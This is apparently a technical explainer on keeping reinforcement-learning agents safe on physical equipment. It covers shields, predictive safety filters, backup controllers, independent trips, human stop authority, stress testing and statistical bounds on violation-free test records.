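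In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agent broke some constraints early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable, but broke none at the end. On real equipment, engineers would need another form of protection during the early period.

The most complex task used a simulated one-legged robot with 11 measured quantities. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot's perfect safety record came from the backup controller rather than from anything the agent had learned. The proof guaranteed less than that record, since it allowed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, or as much as 10% over a 1,000-step episode.

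### Missing variables on real hardware

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test of unmeasured variables on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter used a learned model that compressed camera images into a short list of numbers and predicted how actions would change those numbers.

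The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it had only a colour camera, but lifted it every time when it also had an infrared camera. The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but output an action that left the pan on the hotplate.

A third filter used only the colour camera during the test, but its model had learned to predict infrared images during training. This training enabled the filter to lift the pan in all 20 trials. However, it usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures, because it could not measure temperature during the test.

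Kim and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a sensor reveals the danger. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe moments from unsafe ones, then calculated how much its predictions reduced the initial uncertainty about safety. The reduction was 22% with the colour camera and 80% with the infrared camera. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because most moments were safe and a classifier could score well while missing many of the unsafe ones. The check requires correct safety labels, so engineers need a reliable measurement of the hidden quantity at least while they collect the data.

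Even when a camera captures a hazard, the learned model may discard that information. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), an obstacle appeared only in a robot's camera image. Two of the three learned representations grouped almost every safe case with a hazardous one. The third, trained only on safety labels, separated them better, and its filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two at the same rate of missed hazards.

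The second experiment by Kim and colleagues measured how often a filter meant to prevent spills also blocked harmless pours. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One version of the filter used only a colour camera, which could not distinguish the two cases until rice came out. The other also used a touch sensor on the gripper, which helped to distinguish them. The researchers adjusted both versions to let through about 12% of spills, and each let through 7 of 50. When the bottle was empty, the version with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours, while the camera-only version allowed 18%.

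## Safeguards beyond the action limit and how to test them

The wax-pan test showed that detecting danger does not help unless the software also has a way to escape it. A *predictive safety filter* looks for an escape before it lets the agent act. Engineers can also add safeguards further removed from the agent: a backup controller, an independent trip and a person with authority to stop the experiment.

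### How a predictive safety filter works

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works with any learning algorithm. Besides a model, it needs a *terminal set*, a group of states from which an existing controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The states around a stable resting point are a common choice. At each step, the filter proceeds as follows:

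1. It reads the state and the agent's proposed action, and simulates that action with the model.
2. It searches for a *backup plan*, a sequence of further actions that breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*.
3. If a plan exists, it executes the agent's action. Otherwise it executes the nearest action that does have a plan.
4. If no action has a plan, it falls back on the last valid plan, which is now one step shorter.
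5. Once that plan has run out, the plant is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

Suppose the diverging plant has a = 1.1, actions within ±1 and a terminal set from −5 to 5. The state is 6, the agent proposes +0.5 and the horizon is five steps. The proposal would move the state to 7.1, and four steps of full correction would bring it back only to 5.75. The filter therefore sends about −0.015 instead. This moves the state to about 6.58, and four steps of full correction can then just bring it back to 5.

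A filter with a ten-step horizon would have accepted the agent's +0.5. The table shows how far from zero the plant can be while a backup plan still exists.

| Horizon (steps) | Largest deviation with a backup plan |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 9.96 |

The recoverable set of this plant ends at 10, so a short horizon forbids many states from which the plant could still return.

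In this example, a new plan always exists as long as the model is exact. One may not exist on other plants, because Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller keep the plant within its constraints, and the plant may still leave the terminal set. If no new plan exists, their filter searches again with a shorter horizon. The rest of the old plan is one solution, but the search may find another that stays closer to the agent's proposed action.

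A method that needs less computation simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. As *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, this method can certify a state if the backup policy gets from there to a small set proven to be safe, within a given time and without breaking a constraint. Which states it can certify therefore depends on how good the backup policy is. On the diverging plant, a policy that never uses more than half the permitted effort cannot bring the state back from any deviation above 5, however long the simulation runs.

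### What the filter needs

A backup plan relies on the model's predictions, so the filter needs a bound on the model's error. On the diverging plant, an unexpected push of 0.1 in the same direction at every step shifts the state by 0.6 after five steps, 1.6 after ten and 5.7 after 20. A 20-step plan could therefore miss the terminal set even if it was predicted to end in the middle. The long horizon that widened the filter's range can leave it with no plan that is safe in the worst case. Designers can reduce this problem by planning feedback corrections instead of a fixed list of commands.

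Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints for each later step of the plan, so that the true state stays within the real constraints with a chosen probability. This lets the plant enter poorly known regions cautiously. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting. The filter started with little data, all from near the bottom.

The error bound can be wrong. According to Schoellig and colleagues, Bayesian linear regression, a common way to learn a model and its uncertainty, is overconfident if the engineers chose the wrong form of equation. The filter would then accept plans with too little margin. Falling back on an old plan does not help, because it came from the same model. The robot controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) relies on its last plan in a similar way, to establish that the robot can still reach a safe set on schedule.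 This works only if there are no disturbances or modelling errors.

If errors push the plant into a state from which no valid plan exists, a strict filter has no action to send. In their drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints on the state so that the filter could always find a plan, but this removes the guarantee that the state stays within those constraints.

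The filter also has to finish its search before the next command is due. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that planning for the worst disturbance usually means solving a hard optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long. Li and colleagues train a neural network in advance to propose the backup course, so during operation the software only has to check whether that course stays safe under the worst disturbance. A badly trained network makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe, because the software still checks each course the network proposes. Li and colleagues assume that the terminal set is known and demonstrate the method on one numerical example.

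Another option is to work out every safe combination of state and action before training starts, as Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) do with a mathematical model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*. They treat any state outside the recoverable set as unsafe. During training, the filter only has to move each proposed action to the nearest safe one.

Schäfer and colleagues report successful exploration and stable learning on physical laboratory equipment, which few methods have achieved. However, the equipment had a single degree of freedom, such as one joint that turns. For such equipment, if position, speed and command each take 100 values, the software has to examine a million combinations. With six state variables and one command, the number rises to 100 trillion. The precomputed set is also only as accurate as the model, so it does not suit plants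 that nobody can model well.

### Filters learned from experience

Some researchers train the filter as well as the policy. *Safety Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a model, estimates the model's uncertainty, and trains the filter on that model. As more data is collected, the uncertain regions shrink and the agent has more freedom to act. The method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. That reduction may still be too small for equipment that a single failure would destroy.

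*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses two neural networks and no model of the dynamics. The first estimates the worst harm that would follow each action if the robot then acted to minimise harm. The second changes the agent's action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm within the limit. If every action leads to harm, it moves the agent's action towards the least harmful one.

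The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected zone, such as the space around a person. Over 4,096 runs, the robot stayed out of the zone 80.37% of the time without a filter and 99.95% of the time with it, failing twice. The filtered robot kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. In a harder version, each run began with a push to the robot. The filter raised the safety rate from 21.5% to 85.5%, partly because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the zone. A conventional filter with a much simpler model of the robot reached 84.5% in this version, only one percentage point below the learned filter.

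Learned filters can also be sensitive to their settings. Zhang and colleagues tested one on a simple task where an agent controls the acceleration of a point on a line. With the original maximum penalty for predicted harm, the filter kept every run safe when a safe course existed. The safety rate was 99.99% at half that penalty and 0.01% at a quarter of it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned filter has no formal guarantee and that they ran it on a physical humanoid only as a demonstration, without safety statistics or measurements of the effects of sensor noise or delay. The robot's laser scanner delivered ten scans a second to a controller that acted 50 times a second, so each scan was used for five steps. A robot walking at 1 metre per second moves 10 cm between scans, which could matter near a person.

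### A backup controller

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a system with a backup controller into a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule that determines when that policy acts.

That rule has to allow for the time the handover takes. On the diverging plant, if the monitor and the switch together need two steps and the agent may push at full strength during both, the handover has to start by 6.5. If the monitor waits until 9, the backup cannot save the plant.

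Cao and colleagues blend the two controllers instead of switching abruptly:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × backup's action

The backup's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows, which also shrinks the agent's exploration noise. With λ = 0.6, noise of 0.5 kW becomes 0.2 kW. The agent keeps learning while the backup intervenes, because the agent's action still affects the result. Cao and colleagues tested this on a physical cart that balances a pole. They assume that the sensors measure the full state.

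A blend of two commands within the actuator's range is also within that range, but it may be unsafe for the plant. If the agent steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an even blend drives straight into it. Cao and colleagues also allow hard triggers that depend on the agent's action, and the designer would need them for a plant like this.

The backup controller can also fail. On the four-legged robot simulated by Daneshmand and colleagues, it failed in 8.7% of rescues, more than 40 times the rate on another simulated robot. At 8.7%, a robot that needed rescuing 20 times an hour would fall about every 35 minutes. The researchers state that their agents needed an amount of training that only a simulator can supply, and that they do not claim the method is practical on hardware. Their results also assume a working backup controller. Engineers should therefore test the backup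 before connecting the agent, by starting the backup from many different states and counting how often it succeeds.

### An independent trip

A predictive filter and a backup controller usually depend on the same sensors and actuators as the agent, but a trip should not. For the water tank, the trip could be a thermostat with its own probe that cuts the heater's power supply without going through any computer.

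Suppose the trip used the agent's thermometer instead, and the thermometer began to read low. The agent would increase the heating, the limiter would allow it, and the trip would not act, so the same fault would create the danger and disable the trip. A shared computer can cause the same problem, because if it freezes while the heater is at full power, a trip that runs on it freezes too.

If two safety layers share even a few causes of failure, the second loses most of its benefit. Suppose the limiter and the trip each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared thermometer, both fail in about 1 case in 900. Sharing a power supply, a network, a calibration procedure or the final actuator has the same effect. For example, if both layers control the flow through the same valve, neither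 can stop it when the valve is stuck open.

The trip also has to act early enough. The heating element described earlier is slow, so to keep the tank from exceeding 80 degrees, the trip has to cut the power at 70. The plant must also be safe without power or control, which is usually true of a heater but not of a flying drone.

Two international standards cover such devices. IEC 61508 deals with safety functions that rely on electrical or electronic equipment, including software, and grades them by *safety integrity level*. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 means it fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and level 2 means 0.1% to 1%. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as chemicals. An ordinary control system that does not meet the standard must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. The standard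 also caps the credit for any protection inside the ordinary control system at a tenfold reduction in risk, and this cap would apply to a limiter that runs there.

A learning agent can make accidents more likely by triggering an existing trip more often, even if the trip itself is unchanged. Suppose the trip fails 1% of the times it is needed, and the old controller needed it once in ten years. The trip would then fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If an exploring agent triggers it once a month, it would fail to prevent one about every eight years. Engineers should therefore treat each trip during training as a failure of the other safeguards, and stop training to find the cause.

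Government guidance is more general. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration* lists process models that drift over time and ways around safety processes among the risks. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre summarises the principles in *Joint Guidance*, asking operators to test AI models continuously, set up oversight and include AI in their incident response plans. The agencies encourage operators to follow the principles, but an engineer still needs the standards and the plant's own hazard analysis to decide where to set a trip.

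### A person with authority to stop

A person can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a new noise or a smell of burning, but reacts slowly. At 80 milliseconds a cycle, the engine completes 25 cycles in the two seconds it may take someone to notice a problem and press a button. On a cooling plant that receives a command every five minutes, an operator has time to check the trends and call a colleague.

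The operator needs permission to stop the experiment on suspicion alone, without first asking the people whose results depend on it. The stop button should not depend on the agent's computer or network, and a restart should require a person's decision. The operator also needs to see both the commands the agent proposed and those the limiter sent. If the limiter corrects every command, the plant's measurements can look normal while the policy gets steadily worse.

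### Tests that try to break the system

The conditions in which the safeguards matter rarely occur in ordinary operation, so engineers have to create those conditions to test them. They can first run each test with an artificially low limit, such as a software ceiling of 50 °C when the real ceiling is 70 °C, so that an overshoot of several degrees does no harm. They should then confirm the result closer to the real limit, because many plants behave differently there.

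Engineers should test subsystems that affect one another with all their control loops running. In the two-reactor example with a cross-influence of 0.2, a starting deviation of 0.1 in both reactors more than doubles in eight steps, so engineers can find the instability with deviations a hundredth the size of the limit. They should push both reactors in the same direction at the same time, because independent random noise rarely pushes both the same way for long.

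To test the effect of delay, engineers can delay each command in software by one extra step, then two, and so on until the plant exceeds the artificial limit. In the heating example with a dead time of eight steps, adding two steps that the limiter does not account for takes the tank to 82 degrees instead of 80. From the result, engineers can work out how much margin they need for the longest delay they have measured on the plant. The same test on Zhang and colleagues' humanoid, with scans delayed by 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, would provide the measurement missing from their demonstration.

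To test for sensor faults, engineers can add a false offset to the reading that the agent and limiter receive, while a separate instrument records the true value. The offset should make conditions look safer than they are. Engineers should try both a sudden jump and a slow drift, since a check for sudden changes will miss the drift. They should also freeze the reading at its last value. The trip must stay connected to its own sensor during these tests. Engineers should test it separately by heating its probe until it acts and timing how long the power takes to go off.

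The tests should also include starts near the boundary. An experiment in which the plant stays between −3 and 3 does not test a filter that has to act at 9. In Zhang and colleagues' task with the point on a line, 350 of the 4,096 random starts had no safe course. They reported those starts separately and measured how severe the violations were. A single safety rate for all the starts would not have distinguished failures of the filter from cases where safety was impossible.

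Engineers should then widen the limits in stages. Daneshmand and colleagues did this in simulation by enlarging the region in which the agent could act before the recovery controller took over. On real equipment, engineers should set criteria for each stage beforehand, such as a number of operating hours without a trip and a falling rate of interventions, and return to the previous stage if the plant fails to meet them. A larger region contains states the plant has not visited, so the earlier record does not cover them.

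A low intervention rate also does not show that the agent is safe without the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that training shows how often the two together leave the region, not how often the agent would leave it alone. Anyone who plans to remove a safeguard later needs a separate test without it.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an engine runs for 50,000 cycles without breaking a constraint. If each cycle has the same probability p of a violation and the cycles are independent, the chance of such a run is

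(1 − p)^50,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/50,000, or 0.006%. This is the *rule of three*. After n trials without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of n trials would have no violations.

At 45,000 cycles an hour, the bound corresponds to 2.7 violations an hour. It is this high even though no violations occurred, because 50,000 cycles take only 1.1 hours. To support a claim of at most one violation per 1,000 hours, the engine would have to run for 3,000 hours without one.

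For a safety function that has to act often or continuously, safety integrity level 1 of the safety standard IEC 61508 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating records alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore have to combine tests with proofs, known component failure rates and independent layers of protection.

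The calculation assumes that cycles are independent, but successive cycles are usually similar. Gas trapped in the engine links each cycle to the next, and fuel quality and air temperature change more slowly. Suppose conditions stay the same for blocks of 100 cycles, so that each block is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The 50,000 cycles then amount to only 500 independent trials. The upper bound is now 2.7 unsafe blocks an hour, each containing 100 violations, so the record is compatible with up to 270 violations an hour.

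Conditions that change slowly are harder to test, because a 1.1-hour test covers only one afternoon's weather and one batch of fuel. If a dangerous condition occurs on 5% of days, engineers need to test on 59 separate days for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, so it is quicker to create the condition deliberately.

The policy changes as it learns, so a training run without violations does not establish a violation rate for the final policy. Engineers should freeze the final policy and test it with the same safeguards it will have in use.

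The team should also fix the length of the test beforehand. Suppose that, at the true violation rate, a run of the planned length has only a 5% chance of finishing without a violation. A team that restarts the count after each violation and makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run. Reporting only that run would be misleading, even if every number in the report were correct.

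When a test records violations, the bound rises. With two violations in n trials, it is about 6.3/n. For the two failures in 4,096 simulated walks, this gives 0.15%, three times the observed rate of 0.05%. The bound applies only to walks drawn from the same simulation, not to the physical robot.

### The form of a defensible claim

The claim "the agent trained safely" is too vague to check. A useful claim specifies the harms it covers, the operating range, the assumptions and the evidence. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count only entry into a protected zone as harm. They do not count falls, so "99.95% safe" does not mean that the robot rarely falls. Their evaluation also leaves out how hard the robot hits anything and whether it injures anyone.

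For the water tank, a claim could look like this:

- **Harm:** The water does not exceed 70 °C, whatever the agent sends. The claim does not cover leaks, electric shock or wear on the heater.
- **Operating range:** The tank is full, the water starts at or below 70 °C and the room is no warmer than 30 °C.
- **Assumptions:** The heater delivers at most 2 kW, and the tank loses at least 50 watts for every degree by which the water is warmer than the room.
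- **Evidence:** The engineers calculated the ceiling from these figures, measured the heat loss on several days, and ran the heater at 2 kW for 12 hours in a room at 30 °C. A thermostat with its own probe cuts the power at 75 °C in case an assumption fails, and a technician tests it every month.

Anyone who later changes the plant can check the change against this list. If the owner insulates the tank and the heat loss falls to 40 watts per degree, the claim no longer holds, because 2 kW would then heat the water to 80 °C.
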